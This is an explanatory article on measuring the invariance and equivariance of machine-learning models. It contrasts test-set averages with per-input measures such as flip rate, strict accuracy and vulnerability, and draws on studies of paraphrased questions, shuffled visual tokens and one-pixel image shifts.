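# Evaluating model invariance and equivariance: test-set averages and per-input analysis

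## What are invariance and equivariance, and what does a test-set average measure?

A function is invariant to a set of changes to its input if its output stays the same under those changes, and equivariant if its output changes in a corresponding way. Both ideas are older than machine learning, which uses them because many tasks involve input changes that should either leave the answer the same or change it predictably. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier's answer should not change. But for an object detector, which draws boxes around the things in a picture, the boxes should turn when the picture turns.

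Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x (an image, a question) and returns an output f(x) (a class label, a list of boxes, a sentence). A transformation is a defined change to the input, such as a one-pixel shift, a quarter turn or a rewording. Researchers usually evaluate a model on a test set, a collection of inputs that have known right answers and were not used in training, and report an aggregate metric, one number for the whole set. How much readers can learn about invariance from that number depends on which versions of each input the test set includes.

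### Groups, actions and orbits

An image of a handwritten 4 can be rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. These four rotations form a group, which is a set of operations that meets four requirements. Applying one operation after another gives an operation that is also in the set, as two quarter turns make a half turn. One operation, here the turn by 0°, changes nothing. Every operation has an inverse in the set that undoes it, as a turn by 270° undoes a turn by 90° in the same direction. The operations are also associative, meaning that the bracketing makes no difference in a chain of three. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses these rotations as its running example. A group can also be infinite. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives the example of whole-pixel shifts of an image grid, where a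 shift by (n, m) followed by a shift by (p, q) is a shift by (n + p, m + q), and a shift by (−n, −m) undoes a shift by (n, m).

A group is an abstract set of operations, and a group action specifies what each operation does to a particular kind of object. The identity must leave every object unchanged, and applying one operation and then another must give the same result as applying their combination once. One group can act on several kinds of object. For example, a quarter turn acts on an image by moving its pixels, on a box by moving its corners, and on the label "4" by leaving it unchanged.

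The orbit of an input x is the set of all versions of x that the group produces, {gx : g in G}. The handwritten 4 has an orbit of four images under the four rotations. If every angle is allowed, the orbit is a closed loop in the space of all possible images of that size, which is how *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues, 2023) pictures it. Each input has its own orbit, and an ordinary evaluation tests the model at only one point on it.

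Real test data fit this scheme imperfectly. Zhang (2019) notes in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* that a photograph shifted sideways loses content at one edge and has a gap to fill at the other, so shifting it back does not restore the original. Zhang works around this in two ways. One is to let pixels that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side, which preserves the group structure but produces unnatural images. The other is to crop a moving window from a larger image. Rewordings are further from forming a group, because no fixed rule rewords every sentence and no inverse rule restores the original. The word "orbit" can still be used loosely to mean all the versions of one input that a chosen set of transformations produces.

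### The two definitions

A function f is invariant under a group G if, for every input x and every g in G,

f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if, for every x and g,

f(gx) = g f(x).

In the equivariance formula, transforming the input and then applying the model gives the same result as applying the model and then transforming the output. The transformation g acts on inputs on the left side of the formula and on outputs on the right. Cohen and Welling use separate symbols for the two actions because they need not be the same. Invariance is the special case in which the action on outputs does nothing, which the survey *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the "trivial" action.

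For the handwritten 4, invariance means that the classifier outputs "4" for all four rotated copies. For a detector, suppose the predicted box around a pedestrian has its top left corner at (40, 60) and its bottom right corner at (90, 120), in pixels from the top left of the image. If the pedestrian moves 5 pixels to the right, an equivariant detector moves the box 5 pixels to the right, to (45, 60) and (95, 120). A box that stayed at its old coordinates would be invariant, which is wrong for this task. The box's label, "person", should not change, so the detector should be equivariant in its coordinates and invariant in its labels.

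Cohen and Welling argue that equivariance is generally more useful than invariance inside a network, because features that ignore position cannot show whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. For example, an internal signal for "eye" that is the same wherever the eye appears would not distinguish a face from a jumble of facial parts.

Each formula must hold for every x and every g, so a single counterexample disproves it. Zhang uses the term "periodic invariance" for an in-between case, in which the output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of some number N. If N = 2, an odd shift may change the output, but a test that used only even shifts would not detect this. An evaluator who claims that a model is invariant therefore needs to state which transformations they tested.

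The terms are used even more loosely for language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, uses "invariance" to mean that a model's output stays stable under edits that preserve meaning. It tests "equivariance" with edits that change the meaning and therefore the correct answer. No formula converts the old answer into the new one, so this test needs examples labeled with the new answers.

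### Evaluation data as a table

The data for any of these tests fit into a table with one row per input and one column per transformation. The table below gives an invented example in which a digit classifier labels five images, each in four rotations.

| Image | True digit | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 3 of 4 |
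| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 of 4 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 of 4 |

Ordinary accuracy uses only the 0° column, where the classifier is right on A, B and C, so its accuracy is 60%. To measure accuracy under augmentation, the evaluator transforms the test images and averages the results over the whole table, which gives 10 correct answers out of 20, or 50%. Per-input analysis examines each row separately, and the scores in a row are that input's response profile.

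If the test images are a fair sample of what the classifier will meet in use, ordinary accuracy estimates the chance that it gets the next image right in the orientation in which the image arrives. The whole-table average estimates the same chance when images arrive in all four orientations equally often. Neither average shows how the correct cells are distributed within the rows. In a larger table, 50% could mean that the classifier gets half of the images right in every rotation and the other half wrong in every rotation, so that turning an image never affects whether the answer is right. It could also mean that the classifier gets every image right in some rotations and wrong in others. Comparing columns can miss such changes too. In the table above, accuracy is 60% at both 0° and 90° because image C goes from right to wrong while image E goes from wrong to right.

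Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, set out a table of this kind for language models. Their transformations are prompt templates, fixed wordings into which the evaluator inserts each question. The score Y_ij is 1 if template i and question j together yield a correct response, and 0 otherwise. With J questions, the performance of template i is the column average

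S_i = (1/J) Σ_j Y_ij.

They then study how S_i varies across templates. This gives more information than a single accuracy figure, but the model may still answer different questions correctly under two templates with the same S_i. Filling in the full table for a hundred templates and a thousand questions also requires 100,000 scored responses, whereas a conventional evaluation with one template requires a thousand.

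The result also depends on whether scores are combined within each input before they are averaged across inputs. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* takes a model's worst score over the transformations of each input, so an input earns full credit only if every transformed version does. It then averages these worst scores across inputs, and the final figure no longer shows which transformation caused a failure. Zhao and colleagues keep both the aggregate and the per-input view by plotting the average score at each point of the orbit alongside the scores of one chosen input.

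### Correct answers and consistent answers

The true digit in image D in the table is 2, but the classifier answers "5" in all four rotations, so on that image it is perfectly invariant and always wrong. A program that answers "4" to everything satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g, but it is useless. Consistency compares a model's answers with each other, not with the truth. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes agreement as a property of the model's distribution of answers.

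*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) states that accuracy implies consistency, but consistency does not imply accuracy. In the table, this rule applies only to whole rows. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it under every transformation, its answers must agree. A right answer in one cell guarantees nothing about the other cells, as image C shows. The rule also means that inconsistency implies inaccuracy. If the right answer is the same across a row and the model's answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong, and an evaluator can know this without knowing the right answer.

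In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) use the two comparisons to sort examples into four categories. They record whether the model's answer is correct and give each example a consistency score between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical answers across all variants and 0.8 or above counts as high. If we take the answer at 0° as the model's answer, image A is consistent and correct, C is correct but inconsistent, and E is incorrect and inconsistent. Image D is in the category they call "consistent but inaccurate", which measuring agreement alone cannot detect. The category for image B depends on how we score three matching answers out of four.

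Consistency can also be averaged over a test set. Zhang's 2019 paper on shifts defines "classification consistency" as how often a network gives the same class to two differently shifted copies of an image, averaged over images and shifts, which requires no labels. In the rotation table, predictions agree for 17 of the 30 pairs of different rotations of the same image, about 57%. Twelve of those 17 pairs come from images A and D, one always classified correctly and the other always incorrectly. Both correctness and consistency can be either averaged or read along rows. Kvinge and colleagues observe that most work measures invariance only indirectly, through accuracy or a similar performance score.

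For an equivariant task, the evaluator has to undo the transformation before comparing outputs. If the picture moved 5 pixels to the right, the evaluator moves the new box 5 pixels to the left and checks whether it matches the old one.

### Confidence, overlap and average precision

A cell of the table can hold a probability instead of just right or wrong. Classifiers usually compute a probability for each class and answer with the most probable one. Zhao and colleagues use "confidence" for the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If rotating an image of a 4 lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.55, the answer is still "4", so accuracy doesn't change. In object detection, "confidence" instead means the score that a detector gives to a box it has predicted, whether or not the box is right.

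Predicted boxes are seldom exactly right, so evaluators score how much they overlap the true boxes. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the pedestrian's box, 50 pixels wide and 60 high, was exactly right before the 5-pixel shift, and the detector then failed to move it. The shared area is 45 × 60 = 2,700 square pixels and the combined area is 3,300, which gives an IoU of about 0.82. Under the common rule that an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as correct, this prediction is counted as correct even though equivariance failed completely. For an object only 10 pixels wide, the same failure gives an IoU of one third and counts as a miss.

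Average precision (AP), the standard detection score, is computed from every box a detector predicts for a class. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the version used in the COCO detection challenge. The evaluator ranks the detections by the detector's confidence and matches each in turn to a true object if the IoU reaches a threshold. At each rank, it computes precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). It then replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher level, and AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the headline COCO figure averages over several thresholds and all classes.

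A small example shows how much AP depends on the ranking of boxes by confidence. Suppose a test set contains two true objects and the detector predicts three boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.6. The smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 beyond it, so AP is about 0.83. If the false box's confidence drops to 0.5, both correct boxes rank above it and AP rises to 1, although no box has moved. Because the ranking covers the whole dataset, the false box may come from a different image than the two correct ones, so AP can't be split into a score for each image.

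## How can accuracy stay the same while individual answers change?

Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right, so it doesn't change when one answer becomes wrong and another becomes right, as happened with images C and E in the digit table above.

### Gains, losses and changes between wrong answers

Suppose an evaluator records a model's answers before and after a transformation that should not affect the right answer. On some inputs the model is right both times, and on others it gives the same wrong answer both times. The remaining inputs are those where the answer changed, and they fall into three groups. A share r of all inputs goes from right to wrong, a share u goes from wrong to right, and a share q goes from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. If b is the share on which the model is right both times, its accuracy is b + r before the transformation and b + u after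 it. Therefore

change in accuracy = u − r,

disagreement = r + u + q.

*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states both identities and recommends reporting both quantities. In the digit table, the turn from 0° to 90° has r = 20%, u = 20% and q = 0, so accuracy stays the same and disagreement is 40%. The turn from 0° to 270° also has a disagreement of 40%, but accuracy falls by 20 points. The answer for image C becomes wrong, no wrong answer becomes right, and the answer for image E changes from "3" to "2", both wrong because the true digit is 5. This gives r = 20%, u = 0 and q = 20%.

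A change in accuracy gives only a minimum for the disagreement. If accuracy falls by 5 points, at least 5% of the answers changed. If it stays level, any number from zero up to some maximum may have changed. The share of answers that change from one wrong answer to another, q, has no effect on accuracy, though it can be large when there are many possible wrong answers. On yes/no questions q is always zero, because there is only one wrong answer. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *TIVS* that every flip on such a task changes whether the answer is correct. For a yes/no task, an evaluator can therefore use the disagreement D and the accuracy change Δ to calculate the share of answers that went from right to wrong, r = (D − Δ)/2, and the share that went from wrong to right, u = (D + Δ)/2.

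The ceiling follows from the earlier rule that when a model's answers to one question differ, at least one of them is wrong. If both runs have accuracy a, each is wrong on a share 1 − a of the inputs. The share of inputs with a wrong answer in at least one run is therefore at most 2(1 − a), and the runs can disagree only on those inputs. The disagreement reaches this ceiling when the two sets of errors do not overlap, which is possible only if a is at least one half. Two runs at 99% accuracy can disagree on up to 2% of inputs, two at 95% on up to 10%, and two at 80% on up to 40%.

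Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved a bound of the same form for two classifiers on the same data. The disagreement is at most twice the error rate of the better classifier, plus the extra error of the other. Their smallest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, and four classifiers that each get a different group wrong. Every classifier is 75% accurate, and any two disagree on 50 points, which is the maximum. The proof uses only two lists of answers, so it also applies to one model answering two versions of each input. Real disagreement is usually below the maximum but can still be substantial. In data on criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a conflicting prediction for over 17% of the people.

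### Two models with the same average

The bound applies to a single transformation. With several transformations, the errors can also be spread differently along each row of the table. The invented example below has ten inputs, each in five versions, the first of which is unchanged. A 1 means a right answer and a 0 means a wrong one.

| Input | Model A, versions 0 to 4 | Model B, versions 0 to 4 |
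|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 6 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 |
| 8 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 |
| 9 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 10 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 |

Model A is right on every version of eight inputs and gives the same wrong answer to every version of the other two. Model B is right on four of the five versions of every input. Each model gets eight of ten right in every column, so the two have the same ordinary accuracy and the same accuracy under each transformation.

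Four measures that use the rows do separate them. In these measures, c_jt is the entry for input j in version t, and t = 0 is the unchanged input. N is the number of inputs, and T is the number of transformations, excluding the unchanged version.

Strict accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right in every version, (1/N) Σ_j min_t c_jt. Any-case accuracy is the share that it gets right in at least one version, (1/N) Σ_j max_t c_jt. The worst-case score in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* equals strict accuracy when every individual score is 0 or 1.

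The flip rate and vulnerability compare a model's answers with each other, so they need no labels. The flip rate is the share of the N × T transformed inputs on which the answer differs from the answer to the original. Vulnerability is the share of the N inputs on which at least one transformation changes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) defines both, as "instance flip rate" and "image vulnerability".

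| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (version 0) | 80% | 80% |
| Average accuracy (all versions) | 80% | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 0% |
| Any-case accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 40% |
| Vulnerability | 0% | 100% |

Model B's answer flips on 16 of the 40 transformed inputs. Eight flips come from inputs 1 and 2, where the original answer is wrong and all four transformed versions get a different, correct answer. The other eight come from the remaining eight inputs, where the model answers the original correctly but gets one transformed version wrong. Each column has r = 20% and u = 20%, so Model B's flip rate equals the ceiling of 2(1 − 0.8) = 40%.

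Which model is better depends on the use. Model A is always wrong on inputs 9 and 10, and, as with image D, comparing versions never reveals the error. Model B can be wrong on any input, but its errors show up as disagreements between versions, and a vote over the five versions would correct all of them.

### Strict accuracy falls as the test grows

A row counts toward strict accuracy only if every answer in it is correct, so adding transformations can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged. Model B's strict accuracy is 80% with version 0 alone, then falls to 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% as the other versions are added. By the same reasoning, any-case accuracy and vulnerability can only rise or stay the same. Average accuracy and the flip rate can rise or fall.

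A strict accuracy score thus means little without the list of transformations used to compute it. If a model had an independent 99% chance of being right on each version of each input, its strict accuracy would be 95% with five versions and 37% with a hundred. Adding versions inflates any-case accuracy instead. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions would get at least one of five versions right 97% of the time.

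Wani and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about pictures in four runs of 3,500 images each. Rescaling the picture changed 7.9% of the answers and shifting it changed 6.2%, but the vulnerability was higher for shifts, at 16.8% compared with 7.9% for rescaling. The two measures rank shifting and rescaling differently because each image had eight shifted versions and only one rescaled version. With one version per image, the measures are equal.

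The flips were also concentrated in a minority of images. If every shifted image had the same independent 6.2% chance of a flip, eight shifts would affect about 40% of images, far more than the 16.8% observed. On the affected images, about three of the eight shifts changed the answer on average. Seeing this concentration requires both the flip rate and vulnerability. Across all the alterations tried, 37.6% of images had at least one flip, but that total includes pictures with misleading text pasted onto them, which is a harsher test than a shift.

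### Losses and gains that nearly cancel

In Wani and colleagues' experiment, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right out of 27,944 comparisons, so accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point. Several other experiments have also found nearly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

Qiao and colleagues studied models that convert a picture into a sequence of visual tokens, vectors that each describe part of the picture, and pass them to a language model. They shuffled the tokens randomly and asked TinyLLaVA yes/no questions about whether an object was present. In a pilot with 64 questions, the model got 50 right (78.1%) both with and without shuffling, but four answers differed. Since the questions were yes/no and accuracy was equal, two answers must have changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

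Four flips are too few to estimate a rate. Qiao and colleagues followed up with 192 questions about 32 other images, using three random shuffles. Accuracy changed by −0.17 points on average (95% interval −3.47 to +3.30), while 4.69% of answers changed. That is 27 flips in 576 comparisons, which the yes/no formulas split into 14 losses and 13 gains. Replacing the tokens with random vectors of similar average statistics lowered accuracy by 25 points or more, so losses and gains do not nearly cancel under every change to the tokens. Token order may also matter on some tasks. On 48 questions from a broader benchmark, shuffling led to a net loss of three correct answers.

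*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen. Changing the visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions. Of these, 378 got worse and 320 got better, and the net change in accuracy was not distinguishable from zero.

It is surprising at first sight that a model gains about as many right answers as it loses. A model that is right more than half the time has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and when it changes a wrong answer on a four-option question, only one of the three other options is right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed versions whose weights were stored at lower precision. Compression changes the model rather than the input, but the arithmetic of paired answers is the same. Accuracy moved by 0 to 2% across seven tasks, while up to 13.6% of answers switched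 between right and wrong.

They explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap the two choices only when the margin is small, and margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. When a wrong answer changed, it became right somewhat more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

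This makes a rough balance plausible but doesn't guarantee it. If a third of the changed wrong answers became right, those two rates would produce equal gains and losses for a model with about 47% accuracy. If half became right, gains and losses would be equal at about 57% accuracy. A more accurate model with the same rates would lose more right answers than it gained.

Models can disagree on some inputs even when they were made by the same method. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examined image classifiers converted to 8-bit form for use on devices. Conversions that kept accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. Two conversions that differed only in the 256 sample images used to calibrate them disagreed with each other about as often.

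### Inputs that are exactly equivalent

A shifted picture or a shuffled sequence is arguably not quite the same input, so some changes of answer may be reasonable. This argument is weak in the setting Cha and colleagues studied. A neural field is a small network that stores one picture and returns the colour at any given position. A second network, which they call a reader, predicts from the field what object is pictured.

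Different weights can store exactly the same picture. In a field built from sine functions, for example, adding a full period inside a sine leaves its output unchanged, because sin(z + 2π) = sin(z). But the shift does change the field's internal signals, which the reader HiddenProbe uses to make its predictions. On 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR10, a standard set with ten classes, a one-period shift changed 7.28% of HiddenProbe's predictions, while accuracy changed by only −0.23 points from 57.8% (interval −0.48 to +0.02). Reversing the signs of matching weights changed 10.52% of predictions and raised accuracy by 0.10 points.

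The reader ProbeGen uses only the colours that the field returns. None of its predictions changed, and its accuracy was 57.3%. ProbeGen and HiddenProbe resemble Models A and B, with nearly equal accuracy but very different stability. However, shifts of three periods changed 22.03% of HiddenProbe's predictions and lowered its accuracy by 3.41 points.

With ten classes, the disagreement and the accuracy change no longer determine r and u, because q is unknown. A smaller test by Cha and colleagues on 200 handwritten digits supplies all three. The reader in this test had been trained on transformed weights, but its accuracy still fell from 66.0% to 55.5% when the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons. It lost 38 correct answers and gained 17, which accounts for the fall of 10.5 points. Since 76 predictions changed, the other 21 moved from one wrong digit to another, so a count of changes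 in correctness would miss more than a quarter of the disagreement.

### A rise in accuracy with many losses

Gains can also outnumber losses. Accuracy then rises, which hides the model's failures on inputs it used to get right. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, found an example in hardware design. Engineers write assertions, which are checkable statements of what a circuit must do, such as that x equals y whenever two conditions hold. Aditi asked two language models to write assertions for 40 short hardware programs containing 295 separate behaviours, then repeated the request after rewriting each program without changing its meaning.

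One rewrite replaced all the names in a program with neutral ones such as "id_000". Before scoring, Aditi translated the names in the model's output back to the originals, as an equivariant task requires. An automatic scorer then checked whether the conditions in each assertion were logically equivalent to those in the reference.

Under renaming, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite improved from 159 correct behaviours (53.9%) to 188 (63.7%). It gained 60 and lost 31, so 30.8% of all behaviours switched between right and wrong. The losses are 10.5% of all behaviours (the share r) but 19.5% of those the model originally had right, so readers need to know which denominator an author uses.

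The sample is small. Aditi computed intervals by resampling whole programs because behaviours in the same program share one model response. The interval for the accuracy change runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. The interval for the loss rate is also wide, from 8.8% to 30.6%. But losses occurred in all six combinations of model and rewrite, and affected 9.7% to 27.0% of the originally correct behaviours. Even adding redundant parentheses caused losses. Aditi inspected 30 of the losses by hand and found no scoring errors, although two were violations of the required output format rather than errors of logic.

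Aditi's "any-flip rate" counts only changes between right and wrong, r + u, and leaves out q. Dutta and colleagues count flips the same way. They report that including changes between wrong answers would typically raise their figures on multiple-choice tasks by 20 to 40%. Published flip rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

### Paraphrased questions

The broadest of these experiments, reported in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), varied the wording of questions. It tested 13 language models, all released by 2025, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The models answered in their own words, without random sampling. Sampling can change a model's answers even when the wording stays the same, so testing a model that uses it takes repeated runs.

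The results of this kind of experiment depend on the quality of the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to vary each question's structure or tone while keeping its meaning. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate model checked that each version logically implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. For one set of mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also required a second, stronger model to approve each paraphrase. Agreement with the human reviewers rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%, but the instability remained.

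Average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the difference never exceeded 7.3 points. Faghih and colleagues also compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all wordings. The contrast was sharpest for the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its accuracy was 16.9% whether they scored the original wording or the most common result, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

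Based on the published rates, 22 of the 385 questions went from right to wrong and 22 went from wrong to right, so accuracy did not change. The grading had three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The other 45 differences, about half of the total, were between a wrong answer and no answer. Neither earns credit, but a user who gets a false statement is worse off than one who gets "I don't know". Two different false statements would both count as "incorrect", so the total understates how often the content of the answers changed.

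Strict and any-case accuracy on the same question set lie far from the averages.

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Strict | Any-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 16.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

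GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5 by about 5 points in average accuracy but by about 10 in strict accuracy. All five models behave somewhat like Model B, in that they get some questions right in some wordings but not others. These questions make up 27% of the total for GPT-4.1 and 46% for Qwen-3 4B.

Faghih and colleagues interpret any-case accuracy as a measure of the knowledge a model has, and strict accuracy as a measure of the knowledge it can use reliably. They argue that a model is very unlikely to answer an open question correctly by luck. This argument is reasonable for a question such as "What is the capital of France?" but weaker when only a few answers are plausible. It also weakens as the number of paraphrases grows.

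Strict accuracy has a corresponding weakness, because one faulty paraphrase can fail a whole row. If 2% of paraphrases changed the meaning of their question, and each question had eight paraphrases, about 15% of questions would have at least one that did. Faulty paraphrases could therefore account for part of the gap between average and strict accuracy, although not all of them would produce a wrong answer. The comparison with the most common result is much less affected, since a single faulty paraphrase rarely changes which result is most common.

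On the grade-school mathematics problems, the models lost more correct answers than they gained when the wording changed. All 13 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, by an average of 3.3 to 6.4 points. Most scored above 80% on the original wording, so they had few wrong answers that a paraphrase could correct. Models that had seen the original problems in training would show the same pattern.

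Researchers have not settled whether more capable models are also more stable. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen-3 family were both more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases. In Wani and colleagues' tests on images, Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2B version (65.4% against 61.7%) but less stable. At least one alteration changed its answer on 47.6% of images, against 37.6% for the smaller model.

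## What happens to an image classifier's answer when the picture moves slightly?

A photograph moved sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, so a small shift is a simpler test of invariance than a paraphrase. Researchers can also explain in some detail why small shifts change a model's answer.

### One-pixel shifts in 2018

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six ready-made convolutional networks, which were then the standard type of image classifier. They took 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and made two versions of each, with the picture shifted by one pixel between them. They then recorded how often a network's top answer changed from one version to the other.

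These networks expect pictures of a fixed size, typically 224 × 224 pixels, so Azulay and Weiss fitted photographs to them in four ways. In the first, they cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to 224 × 224, then repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. The third was the same, except that they replaced the black background with colors blended from the nearby pixels. In the fourth, they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

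The table gives the share of pictures on which the top answer changed, for networks from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras.

| Network | Cropped square | Black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

The two copies of ResNet50 have the same design, but the Keras copy changed its answer more than twice as often on cropped pictures. A flip rate is therefore specific to a trained network and a way of preparing the pictures. Azulay and Weiss applied one fixed change to each picture instead of searching for the most damaging shift, as an attacker would, so the figures estimate how often an arbitrary one-pixel change alters the answer.

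### How subsampling breaks invariance

A convolution computes each output value from a small window of the picture and uses the same weights at every position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the grid of output values, called a feature map, also moves one pixel to the right, a property called equivariance. If the network then adds up all the values in the map, the total is the same wherever the pattern lies, which is called invariance. Apart from effects at the edges, a convolutional network made only of these steps would be invariant to whole-pixel shifts of any picture.

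Most networks also subsample, keeping only some of the values in a feature map to save computation. A layer with a "stride" of two keeps every second value in each direction. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when part of an object, such as an eye, is exactly at the center of its window. If the layer keeps the even-numbered positions, an eye at pixel 10 gives a total of 1. An eye at pixel 11 gives a total of 0 because the layer discards the response, so later layers have no signal that the picture contains an eye.

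Zhang gives a less extreme example with max pooling, a common operation that keeps the largest value in each window. Keeping the larger value of each successive pair turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, every pair contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the total doubles from 2 to 4.

By the sampling theorem from signal processing, subsampling fully preserves a signal only if the samples are taken at least twice as often as the signal's fastest variation repeats. A feature map with sharp peaks varies too fast for a coarse grid, so this variation appears in the samples as a false slow pattern. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

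Azulay and Weiss use the theorem to state when a total over the remaining samples is invariant. Let r(x) be the detector's response at position x, and let x_i be the positions that the layer keeps. They call the response "shiftable" if the samples are enough to recover every value in between, through some fixed interpolation function B:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i).

Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

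Σ_x r(x) = K Σ_i r(x_i),

where K is the sum of B over all positions and is the same for every sample. The total over the samples is then a fixed fraction of the full total, which does not change when the picture moves. The eye detector fails this condition because a single sharp peak between two samples leaves no trace in either of them.

The problem grows with depth because the strides multiply. After two layers with a stride of two, only shifts by multiples of 4 pixels are certain to leave the total unchanged. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined stride is 60, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 shifts. To check the effect of depth, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers on early layers, and more often for those on deeper layers.

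### What training on shifted pictures teaches

A network could still learn invariance from examples. Standard training already uses augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training pictures, and random cropping presents the same photograph at many positions. But training rewards consistent answers only on the training pictures, which do not vary in every respect. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the photographs were centered close-ups of the dog's face.

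In one test, 1,000 test pictures were scored by their similarity to the ten most similar training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer on the most typical pictures, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time on the least typical, even though the pictures were cropped in the same way as in training. The average for cropped pictures, about 6%, therefore describes neither group well. Object size has a similar effect. The answer changed roughly 10% of the time for pictures embedded at about the network's expected input size, and roughly 30% of the time for pictures shrunk to 100 pixels.

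Some parts of a network cannot learn to avoid aliasing. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point to the side branches in ResNet networks that subsample with filters one pixel wide. Such a filter multiplies every value by a constant, which scales slow and fast variation equally. Removing only the fast variation requires combining neighboring values, which a one-pixel filter cannot do however much data the network is trained on.

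### Blurring before subsampling

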